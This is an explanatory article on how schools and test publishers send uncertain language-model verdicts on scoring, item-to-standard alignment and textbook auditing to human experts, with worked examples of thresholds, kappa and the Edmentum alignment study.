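# Routing ambiguous cases to experts when language models score tests and audit curriculum content

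## How work is divided between a model and an expert

In educational testing and publishing, routing means deciding whether each decision a computer model makes should stand or go to a human expert. Burleigh (2026) recounts in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that testing companies did this with essay-scoring software well before large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) arrived. Schools and publishers now do it with language models too, because experts cannot read everything and the models still make mistakes.

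Suppose a publisher has 100 mathematics items, each a single test question or task. Each item has a skill statement, which briefly describes the one learning objective the item should measure. The publisher uses a language model to check whether each item matches its statement. The model gives each verdict a confidence score from 0 to 1, which should show how likely the verdict is to be right. Verdicts that score below a threshold of 0.70 go to a mathematics specialist. In this example, the specialist receives 20 verdicts and the publisher accepts the other 80 without review.

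In one item, students add 1/3 and 1/4. The model judges that the item matches its skill statement, "add fractions with different denominators", with confidence 0.96. This is an accepted decision, meaning that it takes effect without human review, and the item goes into the test. In another item with the same skill statement, students work out how much liquid a cook gets from 2/4 cup of milk and 1/4 cup of cream. The model again judges it a match, but with confidence 0.62, so the item joins the review queue, the set of cases that experts see. The expert notices that both denominators are 4, so a student could answer correctly without the skill. She overrules the model and changes the milk to 2/3 cup.

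The system's designers choose whether the expert sees the model's verdict before she decides. In a blind review, she does not. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, human scorers on the Texas state tests never see the software's score, and their own score becomes the final one.

The specialist here does curriculum work, which deals with teaching and testing material and includes matching test items to standards (the official lists of what students should learn) and auditing textbooks and courses for faults. Routing is also common in assessment, which means scoring what students write, from one-sentence answers to essays. A mislabelled item affects more students than a wrong score, which harms only one, because the item reaches everyone who takes the test.

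A test question can also draw thousands of answers, enough to train a program to score that question alone. The Texas scoring engine is one such program. Its developers train it on answers that humans have already scored, and it cannot hold a conversation or follow a prompt. A language model works from written instructions and a scoring guide, or rubric, and can start without scored examples.

Developers can get a confidence score by prompting the language model to state one, by computing it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdicts, or by running the same question several times and counting how often the verdict repeats. In Texas, a separate statistical model uses the engine's outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score.

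### What the threshold does

To see a threshold's drawbacks, the publisher needs to know which verdicts were wrong. Suppose experts have judged all 100 items and found 18 wrong verdicts. The counts below are invented and hold only if the reviewing expert is always right.

| Threshold | Items sent to the expert | Coverage | Wrong verdicts corrected | False alarms | Missed errors | Accuracy of accepted decisions |
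|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 18 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 90% | 5 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 80% | 8 | 12 | 10 | 88% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 60% | 13 | 27 | 5 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 40% | 16 | 44 | 2 | 95% |
| Review everything | 100 | 0% | 18 | 82 | 0 | – |

Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides without review. A missed error is a wrong score or faulty item that is used without being corrected. In this table, a false alarm is a correct verdict that went to the expert anyway. The term also applies when a model marks a sound item or textbook page as faulty.

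Raising the threshold reduces missed errors but takes more of the specialist's time, and each additional error takes more reviews to find. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 20 items to her queue and catches five more errors, or one for every four reviews. The next 20 items yield only three more. If she then reviews the remaining 40, she finds the last two errors, or one for every 20 reviews. Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost of her time and the cost of a missed error. A later section gives a formula for comparing them.

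A testing program can also define the threshold by rank. The Texas engine reports confidence as a percentile, and answers below the tenth percentile go to human scorers. This keeps the scorers' workload fairly predictable, but it does not keep the error rate steady, because many more errors may remain in a difficult batch than in an easy one after the least confident tenth is removed.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that about 80 per cent of decisions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The model in the invented example is well calibrated. Of its 20 verdicts with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.79, 15 (75 per cent) were right, and of its 40 verdicts at 0.90 or above, 38 (95 per cent) were right.

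Routing requires that correct verdicts tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, a property that Burleigh calls discrimination. Good calibration is not enough, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. Suppose a model gives each of 100 verdicts a score of 0.82, and 82 of them are right. Its calibration is perfect, but any threshold either accepts the whole batch or sends it all to the specialist. Developers can repair poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this cannot repair poor discrimination because it leaves the cases in the same order.

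Confidence scores from language models tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so a threshold of 0.5 may send almost no cases to expert review. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting the threshold based on the scores that a given model produces.

### Five ways of choosing what an expert sees

There are five reasons to send a case to an expert: the model's confidence is low, a fixed rule requires it, two judgements disagree, the result is close to a consequential cut-off, or the case was selected at random.

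Selecting items for expert review by low confidence takes little extra work when the model gives a confidence score with each verdict. If the score separates correct verdicts from wrong ones well, the expert's time goes mostly to errors. However, this method misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Suppose an item asks for 1/2 + 1/5 and offers the answers 7/10, 2, 3 and 5. Only 7/10 is below 1, so a student can pick it without adding the fractions. A model that looks at the wording of the question may well call this a match with confidence 0.97, and the item then goes into the test without expert review. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in grading, where a wrong grade given with high confidence is difficult to spot.

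A fixed rule sends a case to an expert when it has a feature that people specified in advance. Texas has one rule for answers with too many words absent from the engine's training sample, and another for very short essays that score above the minimum. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, recommends separate detectors of this kind for any test that relies on automated scores alone, since the ordinary scoring model may not detect strange answers. Rules apply whatever the confidence score, but they catch only the oddities that somebody foresaw and miss fluent, ordinary-looking answers with the wrong score.

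Routing by disagreement means judging every case twice and calling in an expert when the two judgements differ by more than a set amount. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a version used for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. A human scores each essay, and ETS's e-rater program scores it again as a check. If the two scores are close, the human score stands. Otherwise, a second human scores the essay and the two human scores are averaged. Two language models could replace the first human and e-rater. The method can catch a mistake that one judge makes confidently, as long as the other doesn't make it too. Two models with similar training may both accept the item about 1/2 + 1/5, in which case no expert would review it.

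Closeness to a cut-off matters where a small difference in score changes what happens to a person. The State Bar of California uses it, without a model, to decide whose exams get a second reading. According to its *California Bar Exam Grading* (2025), applicants pass after one reading if they score at least 1390 out of 2000 and fail if they score below 1350. For anyone in between, different graders reread all the answers, and the State Bar averages the two readings. Miao, Sinharay and colleagues (2023) examine a similar procedure, called targeted double scoring, in *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders*.

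Having an expert review scores near the cut-off puts the second reading where it is most likely to change a result. However, this method can miss large errors. An applicant who deserved a passing score of 1400 but received 1340 fails without a second reading if 1340 is below the review range. The method also does little for tests that report a full range of scores, because errors far from the cut-off go uncorrected.

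An audit sample is a set of cases chosen at random for experts to check, whatever the model's confidence. ETS recommends human checks on some of the decisions a model would otherwise make alone, as do Alves and Vermeersch. Because every accepted decision has the same chance of selection, the sample gives a fair estimate of how many errors are getting through, including kinds that no one thought to look for. Random selection is a poor way to find individual errors, however.

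An error rate estimated from a small sample can be rough. At a threshold of 0.70, the hypothetical model has 80 accepted decisions, ten of them wrong. A specialist who checks eight of the 80 at random will find one error on average, but she will find none about a third of the time.

### Exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa

Unlike a verdict on an item, which is either right or wrong, a score can be wrong by a little or a lot. Reports on automated scoring commonly use two statistics. Exact agreement is the percentage of cases in which two scorers give the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also accounts for how far apart the scores are and how much agreement would be expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative when agreement is below that level.

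Here an expert and two scoring engines have scored five answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Answer | Expert | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Both engines match the expert on four of five answers, so exact agreement is 80 per cent for each. Engine A is off by one point on its remaining answer, while engine B gave a zero to the best answer in the set.

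QWK starts by squaring the gaps. Engine A's gaps add up to 1 and engine B's to 16. The next step is to work out what the total would be if the engine's scores had no connection with the expert's. To do so, pair each of the expert's five scores with each of the engine's five scores, square the gap in all 25 pairs, and divide the sum by five to bring it back to the scale of five answers. This gives 17 for engine A and 20 for engine B. QWK is 1 minus the actual total divided by the chance total:

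- Engine A: 1 − 1/17 = 0.94
- Engine B: 1 − 16/20 = 0.20

The standard formula, which *DSBench* (2024) gives for an essay-scoring task, also divides each squared gap by the square of the largest possible gap. This divisor cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) both depend on the mix of scores as well as the quality of the scoring. If 90 students out of 100 deserve a 0 and the other 10 deserve a 1, a program that gives everybody a 0 reaches 90 per cent exact agreement but a QWK of 0. ETS cautions that on short scales, exact agreement tends to be high and QWK low. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that QWK's squared penalty is fixed and may not reflect what a rubric treats as a serious mistake. The mix of scores matters especially for routing because answers in a review queue are not a typical selection.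 Part of any difference in QWK between the queue and a random sample may therefore come from the spread of scores in each.

Agreement between two scorers also does not show that their scores are accurate, because both may have misread the rubric in the same way. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* points out that agreement statistics cannot establish how much scoring error there is, or what type.

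### When experts themselves disagree

So far we have assumed that the expert always knows the right answer. This is reasonable in the milk and cream example, because any mathematics teacher who looks at the denominators will see the fault and correct the model's wrong verdict.

A student asked to explain why 1/2 equals 2/4 might write "you just times it by two". The rubric gives a point for a valid reason. One specialist might accept the answer, while another might want the student to say that the top and bottom are both multiplied by two, since multiplying the fraction itself by two would give 1. Both have read the answer carefully, and the rubric does not settle their disagreement. Sending this case to an expert produces a score, but there was no established correct score for the expert to find.

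*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model, and a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the material, such as a brief or vague answer, and remains even with a better model. A low confidence score alone does not show which kind caused it.

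Identifying truly ambiguous cases requires more than one expert opinion on each case. In Burleigh's design, three experts judge every scoring decision independently. The majority view is treated as correct, and a two-to-one split is treated as a sign of real ambiguity. This is sensible, but one expert's careless mistake can also produce a split, and only a second look at the case can rule that out.

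Disagreement among experts also makes errors harder to count. Suppose a panel splits two to one on a case, and one member, picked at random, then reviews it alone. There is a one-in-three chance that the review will return the minority view. If the model had sided with the majority, it would then be recorded as wrong, and the reviewer's change would be recorded as a correction. More reviews by single experts would not fix this. The testing program can average the scores of several readers, or it can specify in the rubric whether "you just times it by two" earns the point.

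## Checking test questions against curriculum standards: the Edmentum study

An adaptive test picks each student's next item based on her earlier answers. Its software relies on the skill statement attached to each item to determine what the item measures. Suppose an item about fractions on a number line has a statement about multiplication attached to it. A student who is good at fractions but weak at multiplication gets it right. The software then raises its estimate of her multiplication skill and gives her harder multiplication items, and her teacher receives a report that wrongly lists multiplication as a strength.

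Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can find such items. All three worked at Edmentum, an American company that sells online courses and tests to schools. Publishers have good reason to automate this check, because item banks keep growing and education authorities keep revising their standards. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Alignment to Content Standards* (Fu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that six to eight experts typically need two or three days to check one test form by hand.

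### How the study built its mismatches

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues started with 3,011 mathematics and reading items for kindergarten to grade 5 (roughly ages five to eleven). Subject experts had already confirmed that each item matched its skill statement. To get wrong pairs as well, the authors paired every item with three other statements from the same grade, which gave 9,033 mismatches and 12,044 pairs in all. One item asks, "What fraction does the location of point S represent on the number line?" It appeared in these four pairs:

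| Kind of pair | Skill statement, shortened |
|---|---|
| Sound | Understand fractions as numbers with a place on the number line |
| Other subject | Sort objects into categories (a reading skill) |
| Other domain | Multiply a one-digit number by a multiple of 10 |
| Neighbouring skill | Write whole numbers as fractions |

A domain is a group of related skills within a subject, such as fractions and ratios. The neighbouring skill comes from the same domain as the correct one, so it is the hardest mismatch to spot. The authors argue that their mismatches resemble real mistakes, since items in working banks do get matched to a neighbouring skill and occasionally to a skill from another subject. But the proportions are artificial, because three quarters of the pairs in this data are wrong, and a publisher would not keep using a bank with that many errors.

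### Accuracy by kind of mismatch

The first of the paper's three studies used two OpenAI language models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Each model received an item and a skill statement and had to reply with one word, "aligned" or "misaligned", with no confidence score. The prompt told it to think step by step, although a one-word reply left no room to write out the steps. It also told the model to avoid "misaligned" without clear evidence, so doubtful items would tend to pass.

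Before the full study, the authors tried different prompts and temperatures on the grade 2 items. Adding four worked examples to the prompt barely changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which went from 0.91 to 0.89 in mathematics and from 0.83 to 0.84 in reading. Temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's replies, mattered more in mathematics, where accuracy was 0.84 at a temperature of 0 and 0.91 at 1. They ran the full study without examples and at a temperature of 1.

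GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo in every grade and in both subjects. In the 11,640 pairs with published error counts, GPT-4o-mini missed 4 per cent of the mismatches from another subject, 11 per cent of those from another domain and 32 per cent of those with a neighbouring skill. It also wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the sound pairs. It missed 45 per cent of the neighbouring-skill mismatches in reading and 20 per cent in mathematics. *Mathfish* (2024), an earlier test of language models on mathematics problems, found the same general pattern. Models did worse at checking a standard the more closely it resembled the correct one.

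Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues then tried to catch more of the subtle mismatches with a stricter prompt, which reversed the earlier instruction and told the model to avoid "aligned" unless the evidence was very clear and direct. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with each prompt on sound pairs and on neighbouring skills.

| Subject and grade | Sound pairs, lenient prompt | Sound pairs, strict prompt | Neighbouring skills, lenient prompt | Neighbouring skills, strict prompt |
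|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, K | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics, 3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics, 4 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics, 5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Reading, K | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Reading, 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Reading, 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
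| Reading, 3 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Reading, 4 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Reading, 5 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

With the lenient prompt, the lowest accuracy on neighbouring skills was 0.45 in mathematics and 0.49 in reading, close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing. The mathematics figure is for kindergarten and is based on only 44 items. With the strict prompt, the lowest accuracy was 0.54 in mathematics and 0.71 in reading. Grade 4 had the lowest reading accuracy with the lenient prompt, but it rose from 0.49 to 0.75 with the strict one, while grade 1 rose from 0.53 to 0.71 and became the lowest.

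Accuracy on sound pairs fell in every row. In grade 5 reading it dropped from 0.79 to 0.45, so the model wrongly flagged more than half of the sound items. Changing the prompt works much like moving a threshold, except that a publisher cannot move it in small, predictable steps. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues consider a missed mismatch worse than a false alarm, because a mismatch can misdirect a student's learning while a false alarm only takes an item out of use until someone reviews it. That is reasonable if the reviews happen quickly, but with this many false alarms they may not.

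### The accuracy figure in the abstract

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4o-mini identified alignment status correctly in about 83 to 94 per cent of cases. In the results table, however, accuracy ranges from 0.77 in grade 3 reading to 0.93 in grade 4 mathematics. The abstract's figures match the range reported for a different statistic, the F1 score.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are mismatches, with recall, the share of mismatches that the model flags:

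F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 is easy to get with this data, because F1 is not the percentage of correct verdicts. Three quarters of the pairs are mismatches, so a program that flagged every pair without checking any would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86 (1.5 / 1.75). GPT-4o-mini scored lower than that, with 0.83 in grade 3 reading and 0.84 in grade 4 reading.

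The mix of pairs also inflates the model's precision, which was between 0.92 and 0.99. In an item bank where nearly all the skill statements are right, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flagged items. The separate accuracies for sound pairs and for each kind of mismatch are more useful to a publisher, because they don't depend on how many of each the data contains.

### Choosing the right skill from a list

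When a state rewrites its standards, a publisher has to find a new skill statement for each old item. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues imitated this task in their second study. They gave GPT-4o-mini an item with all 12 to 36 skill statements for the item's grade and subject, and asked it to name the best match. In separate prompts, they asked for the best three and the best five. They counted an answer as correct if it included the statement that the experts had confirmed.

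The model's first choice was correct for 80.58 per cent of grade 2 mathematics items but only 39.35 per cent of grade 3 reading items. Its top five choices included the correct one for 77.84 per cent of the grade 3 reading items. A list of five could save an expert time because she would compare five statements instead of 33.

The third study tried to make the choice easier by shortening the list. It used a small program, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

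cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If an item has the embedding (3, 4) and a skill statement has (4, 3), their cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A statement with the embedding (5, 0) has a cosine of 15 / 25 = 0.60 with the item, so it ranks lower. In the study, the program compared each item with every skill statement for its grade and subject, then gave the language model the 15 most similar to choose from.

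The last column of the table below shows the percentage of items for which the right skill was among the 15. The language model's accuracy cannot exceed this percentage, because the model cannot choose a skill that the filter has removed. All the other percentages are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Subject and grade | Skills in full list | First choice correct, full list | First choice correct, filtered | Correct skill in top five, full list | Correct skill in top five, filtered | Right skill kept by filter |
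|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, K | 12 | 79.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Mathematics, 1 | 15 | 57.7 | 69.2 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics, 2 | 19 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Mathematics, 3 | 26 | 59.9 | 70.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| Mathematics, 4 | 31 | 70.1 | 78.9 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| Mathematics, 5 | 22 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Reading, K | 32 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
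| Reading, 1 | 30 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Reading, 2 | 31 | 51.6 | 66.4 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 91.7 |
| Reading, 3 | 33 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Reading, 4 | 36 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Reading, 5 | 33 | 69.1 | 61.8 | 97.1 | 83.8 | 86.8 |

The filter raised the share of correct first choices in ten of the twelve rows, and from 62 to 70 per cent across all 3,011 items. The share of items with a correct choice in the top five fell in seven rows, and from 86 to 85 per cent overall, so the paper's claim of consistent gains does not hold for that measure.

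The filter lowered accuracy most in Grade 5 reading. GPT-4o-mini had the right skill in its top five for 97.05 per cent of items with the full list and 83.82 per cent with the filtered list. There were only 68 items, and the filter had removed the right skill for nine of them, so the highest possible score was 86.76 per cent. The larger and more expensive GPT-4o, which the researchers ran only on filtered lists, reached that maximum.

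The filter probably does worse in reading because it matches texts by topic. A mathematics item about fractions shares vocabulary with a skill statement about fractions, but a reading item may be about a shipwreck while its skill statement is about drawing inferences. On its own, the embedding program ranked the right skill first for 36 per cent of grade 5 mathematics items but only 9 per cent of grade 5 reading items.

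In kindergarten and grade 1 mathematics, the filter could not have removed anything, because those grades have only 12 and 15 skills. Yet GPT-4o-mini's first choice improved by 8 percentage points in kindergarten and by 12 in grade 1. Narrowing the list cannot explain the kindergarten gain, which Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues cite as an example of what filtering achieves. The skills may have appeared in a different order, or the model may have given different answers on a second run. Some of the smaller gains elsewhere could have the same cause.

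The abstract's other headline figure, that filtering put the correct skill in the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, also comes from these two grades. With the filter, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each exceed 95 per cent only in these two rows. In the other ten, GPT-4o-mini's figures range from 71 to 93 per cent.

Such a filter will usually help if the model's first choice takes effect without review. If an expert picks from five suggestions, it is safer to give the model the full list, or at least a longer one. Keeping 20 skills instead of 15 would have raised the ceiling in grade 5 reading from 87 to 93 per cent.

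### When two standards fit the same item

One grade 5 reading item tested the meaning of the word "tragic" in a short passage. The experts had matched it to a skill about using context clues, but the model chose one about general strategies for learning vocabulary. The study counts this as an error. But using context clues is itself a vocabulary strategy, so a specialist could reasonably accept either skill. The publisher may want the more specific one, but the prompt did not include that rule.

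The constructed mismatches raise the same problem. The study labelled a pair as misaligned because the statement was not the item's own, and it reports no expert check of whether the statement might fit anyway. In the number-line item, for example, if point S lay at 1 and the line were divided into quarters, a student could answer 4/4, and "write whole numbers as fractions" would describe the task quite well. A model that accepted this pair would be counted as missing an error, even though its verdict was defensible. An unknown share of the 942 neighbouring-skill mismatches that GPT-4o-mini missed may be of this kind. To estimate that share, experts would need to judge a random sample of them blind.

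Statements can overlap across grades too. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes computer-generated mathematics problems written for a grade 6 standard on equations such as *x* + *p* = *q*. They turned out to have the same structure as grade 3 word problems about adding and subtracting. A child can solve "Mia had some stickers, got 5 more and now has 12" with or without an equation, so its wording does not determine which standard it belongs to.

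Fu and colleagues encountered the problem with a different kind of model. They trained small language models on skill-labeled items to sort questions from a college admissions reading and writing test into ten skills. When they examined the mistakes, they found that some skills were too close in meaning for the models to separate reliably.

High accuracy in their study can be misleading. Adding the text of the question to the reading passage and any tables or figures raised the F1 score in one comparison from 0.754 to 0.947, but much of the gain came from stock phrases. For example, every item on the conventions of Standard English asked the same question, so a model could recognise the category without considering what the student had to do. Fu and colleagues therefore removed the question text from their main comparisons.

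Part of the difficulty is that the Edmentum data allows exactly one right skill per item. *EDUMATH* (2025), a paper on computer-generated word problems, has more flexible instructions for judging problems. A problem must address every topic on its list, and it could also involve other topics as long as it doesn't require them. Under a rule like this, "tragic" could match both vocabulary skills, and the publisher would have to decide separately which one the adaptive test should use.

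A prompt can also let the model report borderline matches. Brown, Talbert and Roberts (2025), in *Toward the Use of LLMs to Support Curriculum Mapping to Established Frameworks*, had language models match university courses to a cybersecurity framework and list "direct" and "inferred" matches separately. In an item bank, the inferred matches would be the natural ones for experts to review. Brown and colleagues treated a single expert's mapping as the only source of truth, but accepted that an expert might change her mind after seeing the model's suggestions.

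### The proposal to measure confidence with repeated runs

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues recommend that a model handle the clear-cut items and experts review the ambiguous ones. They suggest running the model several times on each item at different temperatures and sending the item to an expert if the model's choice of skill varies. They tested neither the routing nor this way of measuring confidence. Their models produced a single answer for each task, no expert reviewed a queue of ambiguous items, and the results don't show how many errors such a system would catch.

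The researchers repeated some of the grade 2 trials five times, and the F1 score changed by no more than about one percentage point. This shows that the total number of errors was stable, but the errors could have fallen on different items each time. To judge whether repeated-run confidence is useful, we would need to know which items change between runs and whether those are the ones the model gets wrong.

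If repeated runs on the "tragic" item split between context clues and general vocabulary strategies, that would be a useful sign that the two skills overlap. But if the model chose the general skill every time, the item would not be flagged for review, like any other confident mistake. A later section covers how well repeated runs identify errors when models grade short answers.

The study's two prompts could be used to choose pairs for expert review with fewer runs, only two per item. An expert would review every pair that passed with the lenient prompt but failed with the strict one. The published totals do not show exactly how many pairs did so, but the number would have been large in grade 5 reading, where it would have included at least a third of the sound pairs.

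### Tests on newer models

The Edmentum results describe models from 2024, and current models may do better. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on a related task, though neither used the Edmentum items. In both, the model had to fill in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item, a column for each skill and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. An item can require several skills.

In *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, Fan, Bialo and Li (2026) used a reading test with 20 items and five skills. Earlier researchers had built a reference Q-matrix for the test from expert judgement and from students thinking aloud, then checked it against students' answers. Fan and colleagues measured agreement with this reference using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as quadratic weighted kappa.

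| Model family | May 2025 | Kappa | January 2026 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 3 Pro | 0.42 |
| Claude | 4 Sonnet | 0.33 | 4.5 Sonnet | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 0.26 | V3.2 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT | 4.5 | 0.24 | 5.2 | 0.16 |

Agreement fell in all four families. Four people with long experience of teaching English reading also gave ratings, after training for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the reference better than any of them, while all the newer models did worse than all of them. The four must therefore have scored between 0.42 and 0.63, which is only moderate agreement for trained readers working from the same instructions.

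The fall reflects, at least in part, a stricter reading of "requires". It does not mean that the newer models understood the passages less well. ChatGPT 5.2 marked no item as requiring vocabulary or syntax, explaining that "no item hinges on decoding infrequent words or complex sentence structures". It therefore missed all 16 of the reference's vocabulary and syntax marks, nearly half of the 34 in total. The test is small and the models' answers can vary from run to run, so the exact differences between versions deserve little weight.

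Fan and colleagues also found that ChatGPT 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa = 0.97), but both matched the reference poorly. A publisher who sent experts only the items where the two models disagreed would have missed most of their errors.

*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026), the other study, suggests that newer models do better when the skills are well defined. It tested four models on ten versions of the subtraction 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. Each version required the same four skills, including borrowing from the whole number and simplifying the result, and the prompt explained when each skill applied. DeepSeek v4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 solved all ten and identified every skill. GPT-4o mini, the model from the Edmentum study, solved five and identified all the skills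 in eight.

The models did less well on 11 items from an established fraction test, where the prompts gave only short names for the skills. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the whole Q-matrix at once, the models' majority answers matched 88 per cent of the experts' entries on average, but matched all four entries for only 56 per cent of the items. Having the models solve each item step by step and label the steps lowered these figures to 81 and 36 per cent. The researchers traced many of the disagreements to labelling conventions.

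For example, a student can solve 4 4/12 − 2 by taking 2 from 4 and leaving the fraction alone, but the experts' convention still counts this as basic fraction subtraction because it classifies items by type rather than by the steps a student performs. DeepSeek v4 Flash left the skill out in eight of ten runs. That answer was wrong by the experts' convention, though right by another, and a confidence score based on repeated runs would have been 0.8, high enough to escape review in many systems. Adding the convention to the skill statement would address this directly, whereas more runs would only repeat the model's interpretation.

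Students' answers can provide separate evidence when experts and models disagree. Zhang and colleagues compared their Q-matrices with the responses of 536 test-takers and found that matrices equally close to the experts' version could differ in how well they explained those responses. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) uses a language model to propose the skills each item requires and a statistical model to test the proposal against student data. This test requires responses from enough students, so it cannot replace expert review of new items.

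## Auditing textbooks and university courses

The models in the Edmentum study judged every pair of item and skill statement. A publisher can also ask a model to find the faults in a whole textbook, so that an expert reads only the passages it flags. When the model leaves a page unflagged, the publisher in effect accepts that decision, but it has no confidence score, so the publisher can't use a threshold to decide whether an expert should review the page.

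### How AI Textbook Auditor works

*Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, describes AI Textbook Auditor, a tool they presented in June 2026. It divides the audit among several agents, which are language models with separate instructions.

The editor uploads the book as a PDF. The program either turns each page into an image for a model that can read images or extracts the text. Extracting the text costs less but can garble Romanian letters such as ș and ț. The program uses the table of contents to find the chapters and cuts long ones into pieces of 9,000 characters. Neighbouring pieces overlap by 700 characters, so a cut is less likely to split a code example.

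Two agents then read each piece. The factual agent picks out claims it can check, such as a date or the height of a mountain. In history, geography and literature it searches the web for each claim, while in technical subjects it relies on what the model learned in training. The technical agent looks for faults in code, definitions and reasoning. A subject specialist can give it a list of error types and a list of things to ignore. The computer science list has eight error types, including invalid code, examples whose output contradicts the text, and wrong definitions. Both agents have instructions to return an empty list when they find no clear error, which discourages them from inventing one.

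A separate module checks the Romanian grammar. Cristescu and colleagues list a bias agent as a possible addition to the system, but their trial on a history textbook used one. They do not give its criteria.

The findings of the factual and technical agents go to another model, the Judge, which accepts or rejects each one with a short reason. Its instructions cover two common sources of false alarms: garbled letters that look like mistakes in the book, and legitimate conventions, such as numbering list positions from 1 in the programming language Pascal. The grammar module's findings skip the Judge. The program then merges them with the accepted findings into one table, where each row gives the chapter, the passage, the type of fault, an explanation and a suggested correction.

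The editor ticks the findings she confirms and exports the list. Cristescu and colleagues want an expert to validate every finding before anyone changes the book, because a wrong correction would put an error into a correct page. The editor reads the model's explanation along with the passage, so her review is not blind. She never sees the findings that the Judge rejected, so she can miss a real fault that an agent found.

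### The flags in a computer science textbook

Cristescu and colleagues ran the technical agent on a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook for upper-secondary students. They used the tool's general instructions, without the list of eight error types. It produced 56 flags, and one expert judged them all. The published totals give this breakdown:

| Type of fault flagged | Correct | Debatable | Wrong | Total |
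|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Contradiction | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Five other types | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| All | 35 | 13 | 8 | 56 |

Precision, the share of flags that were right, was 62.5 per cent. Counting the debatable flags as right would raise it to 86 per cent, but those were matters of context or style, and an editor might reasonably leave the text alone. Without the syntax flags, the expert confirmed only 17 of 38 flags, or 45 per cent.

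One syntax fault was the loop `for (l=0; i<5; i++)`, which sets *l* but tests *i*. Other faults took more knowledge to spot. The book defined a perfect number as one whose prime divisors add up to their product, but a perfect number equals the sum of all its divisors apart from itself. The mistake is easy to miss in the book's example, 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 × 2 × 3 both equal 6. The book's definition fails for the next perfect number, 28, which equals 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Its only prime divisors are 2 and 7, which have a sum of 9 and a product of 14.

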